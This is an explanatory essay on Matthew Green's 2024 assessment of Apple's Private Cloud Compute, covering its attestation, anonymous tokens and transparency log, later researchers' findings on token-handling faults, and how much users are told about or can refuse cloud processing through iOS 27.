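# Matthew Green on Apple's Private Cloud Compute

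## What Apple announced and what Green praised

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for running AI requests on servers designed so that nobody, including Apple's own staff, can read the data that passes through them. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024 with Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies how cryptography can protect people's privacy, posted an assessment of PCC the same day. He highly praised the engineering but had doubts about how well outsiders could check the system and how much say users would have in it.

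PCC exists because large AI models do not fit on a phone. Apple had long preferred on-device processing, in which a model runs on the user's own phone or computer and the data never leaves it. Green pointed out that text recognition in Apple's Photos app works this way. He wrote that phone chips keep improving, but too slowly for the generative AI features that technology companies wanted to offer. In its press release, Apple (2024) likewise referred to models "larger than what can fit in their pocket today".

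Protecting the data is harder once it reaches a server. Apple's servers can carry iMessages that they cannot decrypt because they only have to deliver them. A model that summarises an email, however, has to compute on the words. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, explains that the hardware therefore needs unencrypted access to the request. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review from four days later, describes the method as still too slow for large models at cloud scale. A server therefore has to decrypt the email, which raises the question of what stops the server's owner from reading it or saving a copy.

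Apple gave several reasons why most cloud services' promises to protect user data are weak. Outsiders cannot verify a provider's claim that it does not log user data, and a routine update can start the logging by accident. A user's device has no widely available way to confirm which software the server is running. Administrators also need powerful access to keep a large service running, so one might accidentally copy private data while backing up a server during an outage.

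### Apple's five requirements

Apple set itself five requirements for a system that would do better:

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs or for debugging.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits uphold the privacy promises, and the promises do not depend on outside components that might record traffic.
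- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during a serious outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker who wants one particular person's data has to attack the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same software they inspected.

When Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026, it stated in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the five requirements had not changed.

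### Green's thread

Green posted his assessment on both X and Mastodon as a thread of about 20 short posts. In the slightly fuller Mastodon version, he also comments on the load balancer, the component that spreads requests over the servers, and asks directly whether users can opt out. His source was Apple's technical post, so he was praising the design as Apple described it. He had little else to work from, because Apple released its security guide, its research tools and part of the source code to the public only in October 2024, with *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

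Green starts by explaining why phones need servers and what people risk when private data leaves the phone: spying, hacking and "the data hungry business model of Silicon Valley". He says building trustworthy computers is the hardest problem in computer security, but that the field has made many advances and Apple is using almost all of them. He then goes through the protections one at a time and gives his verdict on the design before turning to what he calls the tough questions.

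### One email, step by step

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested which features rely on the cloud. They list the Summarize button in Apple's Mail app as using PCC, and Mail's automatic preview summaries as running on the device.

Before it can send anything, the phone needs proof from Apple's Identity Service that it may use Private Cloud Compute. It gets this by showing that it is genuine Apple hardware. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Identity Service as the only part of the system that a device contacts directly. The Identity Service therefore has access to the user's identity and the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection, but it never receives the email. It gives the phone a Token Granting Token, an anonymous credential that shows the phone is eligible without identifying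 it.

The anonymity comes from a blind signature, a technique from the 1980s in which the signer signs a message without seeing it. Green explains it in his primer *Anonymous credentials* (2026). The device generates a long random serial number and disguises it, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the device removes the disguise and keeps a valid signature on the original number.

In the textbook version with RSA, a standard signature scheme, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a secret exponent d. The device turns its serial number into a value m, picks a random r and sends m·rᵉ mod N. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ·r mod N because (rᵉ)ᵈ = r mod N, and returns the result. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, the issuer's ordinary signature on m. The issuer saw only m multiplied by a random factor, so when it later sees the token, it can recognise its own signature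 but cannot tell which device it signed for.

The phone sends this credential to another Apple service, the Token Granting Service, and receives a batch of One-Time Tokens, which also carry blind signatures. It uses one token for each request. In tests on a Mac, Zhou and colleagues found that the device aims to keep 50 tokens in stock, and that Apple enforces a daily quota by limiting how many it issues. They suspect that Apple uses two kinds of token because a single long-lived one, used repeatedly, would become an identifier. The Token Granting Service receives only a valid credential, with no name, IP address or text.

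Green's thread covers this in half a sentence, noting that Apple is "even using fancy anonymous credentials". By 2026 he was less impressed. Apple's tokens follow a public standard called Privacy Pass, and in *Anonymous credentials* he calls it the least surprising protocol of its kind that anyone could build, interesting mainly because billions of people probably use it. He also warns that if one company both issues and accepts the tokens, and a device fetches each token at the moment of use, the company can compare the times and match the user to the request. Green had Cloudflare in mind, but Apple also issues and accepts its own tokens. Its devices are meant to collect tokens in batches beforehand, which makes the matching harder. However, Dittmar and colleagues found faults in how Apple had implemented the tokens, as did Zhou and colleagues.

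The phone connects to the Token Granting Service through a relay, which hides the phone's IP address from the service, and every later step also uses a relay. Outside companies, including Cloudflare and Fastly, operate the relay. They can see the phone's IP address but cannot decrypt what it sends. Apple can decrypt its part of the traffic but sees it arrive from the relay. Dittmar and colleagues note that this protects the user only as long as Apple and the relay operator do not exchange IP address information.

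Apple's load balancer then gives the phone a list of nodes (individual PCC servers) that are likely to be ready to process the email. The load balancer has a rough description of the type of request so that it can pick nodes with the right model, but it doesn't have the user's identity, the IP address or the text of the email.

Each node provides an attestation, a signed statement from the machine's hardware giving the hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The phone checks the hash against the transparency log, a public record of approved software images. Apple can add entries to this log, but outsiders can detect any removal. If a node's hash does not match an entry, or the node has no valid certificate, the phone will not send it the email.

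Without a log, an attestation would be much less useful. It would show that the node runs particular software, but Apple, or an intruder with Apple's signing keys, could prepare a version that copies emails and run it on a few machines. With the log, that version would have to appear on a list that anyone can read. Apple also promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaced it.

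The attestation can be trusted only if the machine cannot misreport its own software. For this, Apple relied on hardware protections from the iPhone. Secure Boot lets a machine start only software that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the chip, holds the cryptographic keys and prevents anyone from copying them. Green puts these protections first in his list of things Apple got right, as advances that came from years of building secure phones and computers and that Apple was now bringing to servers.

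Green wrote that the signed hashes let a user who trusts the attestation system verify only that the node is running a specific piece of software, which doesn't help someone who doesn't trust that software. Trail of Bits added that the guarantee to users is limited in any case, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

The phone encrypts the email only after these checks. It locks the request with one key, then locks that key so that only the nodes that passed can open it. Green wrote that the phone would "encrypt its request to all servers", and that one of them would process it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Apple states that devices encrypt a request for only a subset of the nodes. But Green had just mentioned the list of servers that the phone gets from Apple, so he may have meant all the servers on that list, which would be correct.

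The phone chooses only a few nodes that can decrypt each request. This matters for non-targetability because an attacker who breaks into one node can read only a small share of the traffic. If every node could decrypt every request, the attacker could read any email that reached the compromised node. The load balancer also cannot send a particular person's emails to that node, because it has no information about who is making the request.

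Green said that the load balancer keeps any one server from processing all of a user's requests, which slightly overstates the protection it provides. Apple treats the load balancer as something an attacker might take over, and offers a statistical audit of its choices as a safeguard. But Trail of Bits argued that an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a node could probably fake the statistics unless the audit was done at the network level.

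The encrypted email travels through the relay to a gateway at Apple. The gateway removes an outer layer of encryption, checks the One-Time Token and passes the rest on. It has no key to decrypt the email, and it doesn't receive the user's name or IP address.

The node has the key, so it decrypts the email, runs the model and returns the summary. One machine in Apple's data centre therefore handles the full text. The machine receives no IP address or account name with the email, but the email itself probably contains several names. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple can strip identifying details from the data that accompanies a request but has virtually no way of stripping them all from the request itself. At this step, the user's privacy depends on keeping people from accessing the machine's contents.

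Apple did that by leaving out debugging tools, general-purpose logging, and the remote shell that administrators normally use to log in to a distant server. Only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. Trail of Bits saw a drawback in this, since engineers who collect so little data may not notice when a model's answers get worse.

Finally, the node must not keep the email. The program that ran the model deletes the data when it finishes, and the system regularly recycles the memory that held it. The Secure Enclave also creates new random encryption keys for the node's storage at every reboot and does not save the old ones, so anything still on the disk becomes unreadable. Green singled out this re-keying and wiping as support for the claim that the software is stateless.

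Deletion at reboot is the stronger of the two kinds because it destroys stored data cryptographically. Between reboots, the user depends on the software to delete what it should. Dittmar and colleagues observe that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request it has read. The phone therefore relies on the attestation and the log to identify the software that will do the deleting. Green hedged accordingly, writing in the thread that the software "allegedly" keeps nothing between requests. Two years later, in *The future of Siri, or: why private inference isn't private enough* (2026), he still qualified the same claim with "in theory".

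### The hardware and the verdict

Green was least sure of the protections against physical tampering. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Green said he could not tell whether this prevents hardware attacks, "but it seems like a start".

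That was a fair reading, because Apple does not claim to have ruled out such attacks. It assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a node might extract the data being processed there. It argues that attacking many machines would cost too much and attract attention, and that attacking only a few would not let the attacker choose a victim.

Trail of Bits had reason to be cautious about the chips. Earlier in 2024 it had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let one user of a machine read the output of a language model another user was running on it. Apple's M2 chips still had the flaw in June. The firm thought non-targetability might help, since an attacker would struggle to get onto the same machine as a particular person.

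Overall, Green called PCC "a very thoughtful design". He wrote that a first-rate team with an enormous budget would probably come up with something like it if asked for the best private cloud it could make. This compares PCC with what anyone knew how to build in 2024, but doesn't establish how secure such a system is. Trail of Bits, which recommended Green's thread to its readers, took much the same view. It called the conventional security excellent and described PCC as a well-chosen combination of established technologies, with no breakthrough in computing on encrypted data.

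Green also approved of PCC because he thought Apple was making a real commitment not to look at users' data. He argued that the biggest adversary for many people is the company that sold them the device, rather than a spy agency. He also thought the realistic alternative to on-device processing was to send the same data to OpenAI or "someplace sketchier".

Against all this he set three doubts:

- Researchers would get only some of the source code, and would have to take the compiled software apart to find out whether it did anything unexpected.
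- Users would not choose to have their data sent to PCC, and Apple might not even tell them when it happened.
- Flaws in the hardware, the attestation system or the software could be hard to detect, even for experts.

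## What outside researchers can check

Green's first doubt was about the software itself, because an attestation identifies the software on a node but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Apple's answer was to publish the software images, but Green saw a "sticky point" because Apple would publish only some of the source code. Researchers would also get a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on which to run the software, but they would have to reverse-engineer the parts without published source code, which Green called "a little suboptimal".

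Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, discarding most of the names, comments and structure that make it readable. Reverse engineering means working back from those instructions to what the program does. Security researchers routinely do this with iPhone software, but it is slow and they can easily miss things. Green was describing Apple's own plan. In June 2024, Apple promised to publish only "a subset of the security-critical PCC source code". It also promised to include two low-level components unencrypted, the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware, which it had not done on any earlier platform.

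Opinions on this differed. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) thought the verifiable transparency was among the most impressive parts of the design. Michael Tsai (2024), a Mac developer, collected reactions on his blog, and several were much harsher than Green's. Jeff Johnson, another developer, called the transparency "a bad joke" because researchers would have to reverse-engineer almost everything. The security analyst Rich Mogull took the publication of the images as a sign of Apple's confidence, but Tsai replied that a compiled image is still somewhat obscure. Trail of Bits expected Apple's custom machine-learning hardware to be difficult, perhaps impossible, to reverse-engineer.

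Johnson went too far when he called this the opposite of transparency. A node runs the compiled image and attests to its hash, while source code can differ from what the node runs. If Apple published only one of the two, the image would be the better evidence, though it is much harder to read.

### What Apple released in October 2024

Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to its research tools, then opened them to everyone in October 2024. Apple published a security guide that explains the design in detail and discusses how it should hold up under various attacks. It also released the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory.

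With the VRE, a researcher can download the images, check the log for consistency, start a release and send it requests. The researcher can also modify the software and watch what happens, which nobody outside Apple could do on a production node. Apple adapted the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to run in a virtual machine, but says that the software above them runs identically. The VRE also includes a virtual Secure Enclave and runs demonstration models.

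Apple named four projects among those whose source code it was releasing:

- CloudAttestation, which builds and checks the nodes' attestations.
- Thimble, which includes the program on the user's device that enforces the check against the log.
- splunkloggingd, which filters the logs that may leave a node.
- srd_tools, which contains the VRE's own tools.

These choices were sensible because they cover some of the places where a mistake would do the most damage. Trail of Bits had written in June that nobody could judge the restricted logging without knowing exactly what the logs would contain. Researchers could now at least read the filter. But the licence was restrictive. In a second collection of reactions, Tsai quoted the security researcher Saagar Jha, who pointed out that the code was not open source and that the licence lasted only 90 days.

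Apple also offered to pay for vulnerabilities, at rates it described as comparable to those for the iPhone's operating system:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Obtaining request data or sensitive details about requests outside the trust boundary, through a remote attack | $250,000 |
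| Obtaining request data or other sensitive user information from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure of data through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

The release satisfied the practical part of Green's objection by giving researchers the images, a way to run them, a guide to what they were examining and a financial incentive to do the work. It did not resolve his complaint about the source code, most obviously because Apple still published only some of it. Green repeated the complaint in a January 2025 blog post, *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. He first wrote that Apple was "unfortunately" not publishing the source code, and later added a correction saying that it was not publishing all of it.

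Apple has not changed its policy since. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a version of the security guide in which Apple still offered source code only for "certain security-critical PCC components". There was also more to inspect, because the guide now covered software for generating images, synthesising speech, analysing home security video and running agents that use tools over several turns of a conversation.

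In June 2026, Apple promised to publish all the compiled software and provide research tools for the nodes in Google's data centres. It also promised access to live nodes in a research mode through its bounty programme. That would go further than the VRE, because researchers would work on real servers.

### Matching source code to the running software

Even if Apple had published its full source code and researchers had found nothing wrong with it, they would still have needed to check that Apple compiled that exact code into the image on the node. The usual way to check is a reproducible build, in which researchers compile the published code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the software Apple shipped. If the two are identical, their hashes also match, so researchers can connect the source code to the attestation.

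Ordinary compilation often fails this test for trivial reasons. The compiler may insert the build time or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer, and one different byte changes the hash. Dittmar and colleagues reported in 2026 that PCC has no reproducible builds and that Apple's compiled programs contain no symbols, the names of functions and variables that help reverse engineers understand the code.

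Apple is not unusual in this. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 applications that use confidential computing, processor features that shield data in use from the machine's operator. Like PCC, these applications depend on attestation. For 88 of them, the developers did not supply the source code, a reference version to compare it with, or either one. The researchers could reproduce only 10 of the remaining 27, and for three of those 10 they used unpublished information from the developers. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, 10 said they did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it at all. The sample did not include PCC, and Apple at least publishes its images, unlike many developers of the applications studied.

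Source code could perhaps be linked to an image while both stay private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) builds on an earlier proposal by Hugenroth and colleagues to compile software on a machine that itself provides an attestation. The machine hashes the source code, compiles it, hashes the result and signs a certificate that links the two hashes. Outsiders must be able to inspect the build program, but they never receive the product's source code. This might suit a company like Apple, which could show its code to an auditor without publishing it. The auditor would still have to read the code and decide whether it was safe, and everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

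### What reverse engineering found

Dittmar and colleagues did the kind of work Green had expected researchers would have to do. They reverse-engineered the PCC software on Apple's devices, first on a Mac and then on an iPhone that Apple supplies for security research. They also edited the tokens stored on a device and watched how Apple's servers responded. The devices followed Apple's published protocol for sending requests, but the researchers found several faults in the handling of tokens.

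A One-Time Token should work for only one request. The researchers restored a spent token from a backup and were able to use it between two and five times before the servers rejected it. They restarted the device and invalidated its Token Granting Token to make sure the device had not fetched a new One-Time Token.

Apple's documentation described a check that each One-Time Token came from the Token Granting Token sent with it. The researchers replaced one or both kinds of token with tokens from a second Mac, and the requests succeeded in every combination, so Apple's servers were not making this check.

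The node did not check the signature on the Token Granting Token. It rejected a token that consisted entirely of zeros, but accepted one when the researchers overwrote only the signature, and again when they also overwrote the token's type and serial number. An attacker would still need a valid One-Time Token to get a request through, but the flaw could undermine Apple's plan to use the Token Granting Token against abuse in the future.

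The unchecked signature supports Green's objection most directly. Apple's published source code contains a signature check, but the check did not seem to be active on the live service. A researcher who had read only the code would have concluded that Apple's nodes verified the signature. If a configuration setting had turned the check off, even a reproducible build might not have exposed the difference.

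**A link between requests.** In Privacy Pass, the standard that Apple's tokens follow, each token has a random serial number, or nonce. Apple instead calculates the nonce of each One-Time Token from the device's Token Granting Token (TGT) and a salt, an extra value that differs for each token:

nonce = SHA256(TGT || salt)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the two bars mean that the device joins the two values before hashing them. Nobody can work backwards from the nonce to the TGT, but anyone who has the TGT, the salt and the One-Time Token can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. One TGT produces many One-Time Tokens, so someone with all these values could identify requests from the same device.

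Apple limits the danger by making all three parts available only to the node that handles the request. The gateway needs the One-Time Token to authorise the request, so the phone sends that token outside the encrypted part. It sends the TGT inside the encrypted part, where only the node can read it. The Token Granting Service also receives the TGT when it issues tokens, but it signs the tokens blind, so it can't read their nonces.

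Even without the salt, a node that kept its data could link requests that contained the same TGT. The salt adds a way to tie that TGT to a token that the gateway has also seen. The TGT does not name the user, though the text of a request might. Apple's source code suggests that the salt exists so that the node can check whether a token came from a particular TGT. The live service skipped that check, so Apple had accepted the privacy risk without getting the benefit.

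Most of these faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much they use it. None of them let the researchers read another person's request. Dittmar and colleagues reported the faults to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple acknowledged the reports, thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The researchers also built a chatbot that sent each question to PCC without any earlier conversation, and found no sign that previous requests affected the answers. This fits Apple's claim that nodes keep nothing, but it is weak evidence because a server could store every request and never use it in an answer.

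### Whether the logged image is the one running

In June 2024, Tsai raised the more basic question of how anyone could tell whether the image in the log was the one running on the node. He still found this unclear after reading Mogull's explanation.

The phone checks that a node's attested hash appears in the log before encrypting a request to it. Researchers can hash the published image and compare the result with the log entry. These checks don't establish that the attestation itself is genuine. Khaos Tian, a developer quoted by Tsai, asked whether Apple could fake an attestation, since Apple manages the private key on which all the other keys depend.

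Apple could, in principle, fake an attestation. A Hacker News commenter in Tsai's October collection explained that every attestation relies on a certificate stating that a particular key was generated inside a genuine processor, and Apple issues that certificate for its own chips. If Apple certified a key made somewhere else, whoever held the key could sign the hash of an approved image while running a different one, and nobody could detect this remotely.

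Apple's defence is to involve several of its own teams and outside observers in preparing each server. Apple (2026) has also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's assertions about its controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit makes fraud harder to hide, but an outside researcher cannot repeat it from a Mac.

Francisco Tolmasky, another of the critics Tsai quoted, suggested imagining the same system run by Facebook. People he asked said they would not trust that version, and he concluded that none of PCC was really verifiable. That conclusion was too broad, because outsiders can check the log and the published images whichever company runs the system. He was right, though, that users have to trust Apple to certify only genuine chips.

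### A known program can still misbehave

Even if the attestation is honest and the node is running the image in the log, Green's original point still applies, because a hash identifies a program without describing its behaviour. Trail of Bits expected Apple's design to prevent attacks that alter machine-learning software while it runs, because Apple signs all the code, uses the compiled language Swift, and does not let nodes generate new code while running. Many other machine-learning systems do generate code while running, and Trail of Bits had demonstrated attacks that swap a model's contents as it loads. But Apple's protections do not help if the approved program is itself the problem.

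In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested Green's point experimentally. They studied Apple Reference Image, a system Apple announced in September 2026 for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw photograph to PCC, which checks its signatures and turns it into a viewable JPEG. Husain and Nguyen asked whether attestation could prove that the software did not also learn from the picture.

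They describe the client's rule for accepting a program B as follows, where m(B) is the program's hash:

accept B if the attestation of m(B) verifies and m(B) is in the log

The rule doesn't cover what B does with the data. Husain and Nguyen note that Haldar, Chandra and Franz drew the same distinction in 2004, when they argued that attestation certifies which program is running, but people must trust the program's vendor about the rest.

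Husain and Nguyen then built a small imitation of the system with two servers and a client. Both servers resized a photograph and returned it as a JPEG. The second also ran one training step on a 64×64-pixel copy and stored part of the gradient, the numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model. The researchers put both programs' hashes in the log and sent each server 27 public-domain photographs. Both servers passed every check and returned identical files. When the researchers removed the second program's hash from the log, the client rejected that program, which confirmed that the checks worked.

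The stored gradient was effectively a copy of the small picture. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input x by its weights W and adds a bias b. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the weights equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by x:

∇W = (∇b) · x, so x = ∇W / ∇b

Anyone with both gradients can therefore recover the picture by division if ∇b is not zero. The largest error in any pixel value was 6 × 10⁻⁸, from rounding. The file took up about 48 KB, the size of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each at four bytes per value. In the test with 27 photographs, the second server was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower than the first.

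This shows a limit of attestation, but it is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. Husain and Nguyen did not use Apple's servers or the VRE, and they approved both programs themselves. Their second server could also write to an ordinary disk, whereas a PCC node loses its storage keys at every reboot and restricts what can leave the machine. Exact recovery also depended on a simple network and a gradient from a single picture.

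The two programs had different hashes. A phone would accept both, but researchers would see two entries in the log and could take each image apart to look for code that saved gradients. So publication gives researchers a real chance of catching a bad program, though perhaps only after it has processed requests, because Apple can take up to 90 days to publish an image.

Finding such code could still be difficult. Husain and Nguyen argue that a reviewer would have to examine the model's weights, the configuration and the permissions as well as the ordinary code, because the code that runs a neural network may not show how it will behave. Trail of Bits had raised a related concern in June 2024, writing that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing if PCC only ran models, but probably not if Apple also trained them there, because a trained model keeps some of its training data in its weights.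 It asked Apple to say whether it would ever use PCC for training.

Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple bar the photograph software from keeping gradients or anything else it does not need. They also want Apple to give the software only temporary memory, and to block permanent storage and outgoing connections unless an independent reviewer has checked them. Researchers could then focus on whether the software can save or send data, which is probably easier than working out the purpose of every calculation it makes.

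## Whether users are told and can refuse

Green's second doubt was about how much say users would have. "You won't opt into this, you won't necessarily even be told it's happening," he wrote, and he called whether users can opt out the most important of his tough questions. He also predicted that once a company can "safely" send work to the cloud, it will be tempted to stop doing that work on the phone, and he said this prediction made him sad.

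Green combined these complaints, but fixing one would not fix the others. Apple could ask users once for permission to use PCC and never tell them which requests went there, or it could notify them of every request without letting them stop any. It could also ask and inform everyone while still moving more work off the device.

### Opting in and out

At first, Apple did better than Green expected. In late 2024, Apple Intelligence was off until the user turned it on, although the user was agreeing to the whole set of features and not specifically to the cloud. In January 2025, iOS 18.3 began turning the features on automatically during iPhone setup, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in MacTrast's *macOS Sequoia 15.3, iOS 18.3, and iPadOS 18.3 Updates*. Users could still turn them all off with one switch in Settings. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, described the change as a move from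 opt-in to opt-out. Apple Intelligence stayed off for people who had already switched it off, according to Popular Science's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence on all your Apple devices*.

Apple removed the single switch in iOS 27, released on 14 September 2026. It describes the new Apple Intelligence as "automatically available on eligible devices as part of the operating system". On 15 September, the security researcher Will Dormann (2026) posted that the update had also turned the features back on for people who had disabled them. Dormann was only one user, but his account is consistent with Apple's description.

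iOS 27 users can still turn off individual features. Shanklin (2026), in *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*, a guide for the technology site Engadget, tells readers that they have "a lot of control". A summary of the guide, InternetUA's *Як вимкнути або обмежити Apple Intelligence на iPhone* (2026), lists 13 separate settings. Nine are switches for Siri and for features in apps such as Mail, Messages, Phone and Journal. The other four are in Screen Time, the part of Settings that parents use to restrict a child's phone. They block writing assistance, image creation, help with mathematics, and extensions that pass requests to outside services such as ChatGPT.

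Even Dormann, an expert, found the settings confusing. The Screen Time settings have no effect until the user turns on another setting, which is off by default. The same page offers a choice between the new Siri and "Siri Classic", but he found that choosing the classic version changed none of the settings below it. He could not tell which combination used less AI, or whether Apple had put more AI settings elsewhere.

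It has also become harder to avoid the features by just not using them. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Klosowski (2026) explains that Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search tool. Someone who pulls down on the screen to find an app or a contact now also invokes Siri.

Green was wrong about opting in for the first few months and has been right since. In his January 2025 post, *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, he thought good services might offer people a choice, but their options would probably be "pretty limited" if AI became ubiquitous. iOS 27 is a fairly good example of such limits.

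### Which requests leave the device

Dittmar and colleagues tested 14 features on macOS 15.4, a version from 2025, to find out which ones used PCC. Seven did and seven ran on the Mac:

| Where the feature appears | Ran on the Mac | Used PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools | Proofread; Rewrite; Make Friendly, Professional or Concise | Summarize; Create Key Points; Make List; Make Table; Custom Instruction |
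| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | Summarize; Smart Reply |
| Images | Image generation; Genmoji (custom emoji); photo clean-up | None |

The Mac rewrote a whole letter locally but sent the same letter to Apple's servers to turn it into a list, a difference few users could have guessed. A background program routed these requests without telling the user, and the researchers found no setting that restricted the system to local models.

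An email appears to go to a PCC node when the user asks for a full summary or uses Smart Reply, but not merely because it arrives. The paper contains a more alarming claim, that once someone turns on Apple Intelligence, the system summarises all their emails and therefore sends them all to PCC. The researchers' own table contradicts this by listing Mail's automatic previews as local. The table is probably right, because Apple stated in a December 2025 privacy notice that on-device models produce the preview summaries of emails, messages and notifications.

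Apple's notice would not have helped a user predict the rest of the table. Its example of a request that "may" go to PCC was proofreading an email, which ran locally in the test. Apple also wrote that a model on the device analyses each task to see whether the device can complete it. Dittmar and colleagues describe a simpler rule, in which the device forwards the types of request that its local models cannot handle. If they are right, Apple could tell users in advance by putting a small cloud symbol next to the relevant buttons.

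### What users can find out afterwards

Apple lets users look up what their device has sent. The Apple Intelligence Report, called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report on newer systems, is under Privacy & Security in Settings. It lists requests that PCC processed, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to outside services such as ChatGPT if the user has enabled them. Dittmar and colleagues write that users can also check the status of the cloud's software there.

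Most cloud services offer nothing like this report, but few people will ever read it. Apple says in its Mac guide that the report covers the last 15 minutes by default and that users can extend this to seven days. To read it, they have to export a file in JSON, a format meant for programs, and open it in a text reader. Apple also warns that the report may leave out recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

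Staff at 9to5Mac checked their reports and found them all empty. The site thought its staff either rarely used Apple Intelligence or used only features that ran on the device. The short default period might also explain this, since a user who looks an hour after summarising an email would see nothing.

Apple gives advance notice in a few cases. 9to5Mac reported in July 2026, in *Apple adds new popup for AI features*, that Apple now asks for permission before some features, including a tool for generating shapes in its office apps, send data to Google's cloud. Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that Apple also asks iOS 27 users to opt in before they share data to improve its models. Apple may also show an alert in Settings if a device detects inconsistencies with PCC, but this alert does not tell users about ordinary requests.

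Apple therefore seems to ask users when their data goes to another company's cloud or when Apple wants to keep it, but to treat an ordinary PCC request as an extension of the phone. That is consistent if PCC is as private as the phone, which Green did not believe. In January 2025 he called PCC "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", because it depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right.

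### Refusing only the cloud

Many people who worry about PCC don't object to AI that runs on their own phone. Until iOS 27, they could turn off Apple Intelligence altogether, but this also removed the features that never sent data off the phone. They wanted a setting that kept those features and blocked the rest.

In June 2026, someone asked on Apple's developer forum, in a thread titled *Apple Intelligence Management*, whether organisations could allow Apple Intelligence only if it ran on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple does not "provide a way to limit access to only on-device Apple Intelligence features", but that organisations could manage or turn off the individual features that might use PCC.

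An ordinary user can try the same thing, but first has to know which features to turn off. Apple's published list of features that rely on server models includes Siri AI, Image Playground, three photo-editing tools, cloud models in the Shortcuts app, and other developers' apps that use PCC. Apple says the list is incomplete.

The available switches also don't separate on-device features from cloud features. In an earlier guide, Apple explained how to block Writing Tools through Screen Time. According to Dittmar and colleagues' table, someone who did this to keep summaries off the cloud would also have lost proofreading and rewriting, which ran locally. 9to5Mac reasonably called Apple Intelligence "mostly an all-or-nothing feature set".

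There is a good case for letting the device decide. A user who wants a summary doesn't know whether the phone's model can write a decent one, but the system's designers do. PCC's protections apply to every request, so they also cover people who would never open a privacy setting. Asking each time would soon annoy people, and most would probably tap "Allow" without reading. Green made a similar point when he joked that companies in the EU would respond to AI by inventing a new kind of cookie banner.

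This is a strong argument against a prompt for every request, but a weak one against a local-only setting, which a user would have to choose only once. A lawyer who knows nothing about model sizes might still know that no client's letter should leave the laptop. Features would disappear or get worse for users who chose the setting, and some would blame Apple. But the technical obstacle looks small. The device already decides where to send each request, and the person who asked the forum question noted that Apple was giving app developers a way to keep their own AI requests on the device.

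### The temptation to use the cloud

Green's third complaint was a prediction that cloud processing would displace local processing. "Once you can 'safely' outsource tasks to the cloud, why bother doing them locally," he wrote. In a harsher reaction, which Tsai collected in June 2024, Francisco Tolmasky called PCC a "shell game" in which Apple had talked about local processing and then swapped in servers.

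Better evidence for the prediction would be a task moved from the phone to the cloud, especially if phones could still do it about as well. New cloud features alone would not confirm the prediction, because phones may be unable to run them.

Image generation is the closest example so far. It ran on the Mac in Dittmar and colleagues' test. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced a new version of Image Playground whose model runs on PCC, and according to its September privacy notice, the device sends the user's description there. Apple's Clean Up tool for photos also ran locally in the test, and Apple now lists it among the features that rely on server models. That change may matter more for privacy, since the server presumably needs at least part of the photograph.

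In both cases Apple also improved the feature. Image Playground can now produce photorealistic pictures, and Apple promises more realistic results when Clean Up fills in the background behind a removed object. So Apple may have moved the work because phones could not do it well enough, the reason it gave for building PCC. But Apple mentions no local alternative in its notice for users who were satisfied with the old pictures and would rather not send anything.

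Apple has also changed its privacy notice, which in December 2025 described models as running entirely on the device "when possible". The September 2026 version uses "in many cases", which no longer suggests that the device comes first. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because Apple still uses the older phrase on another support page.

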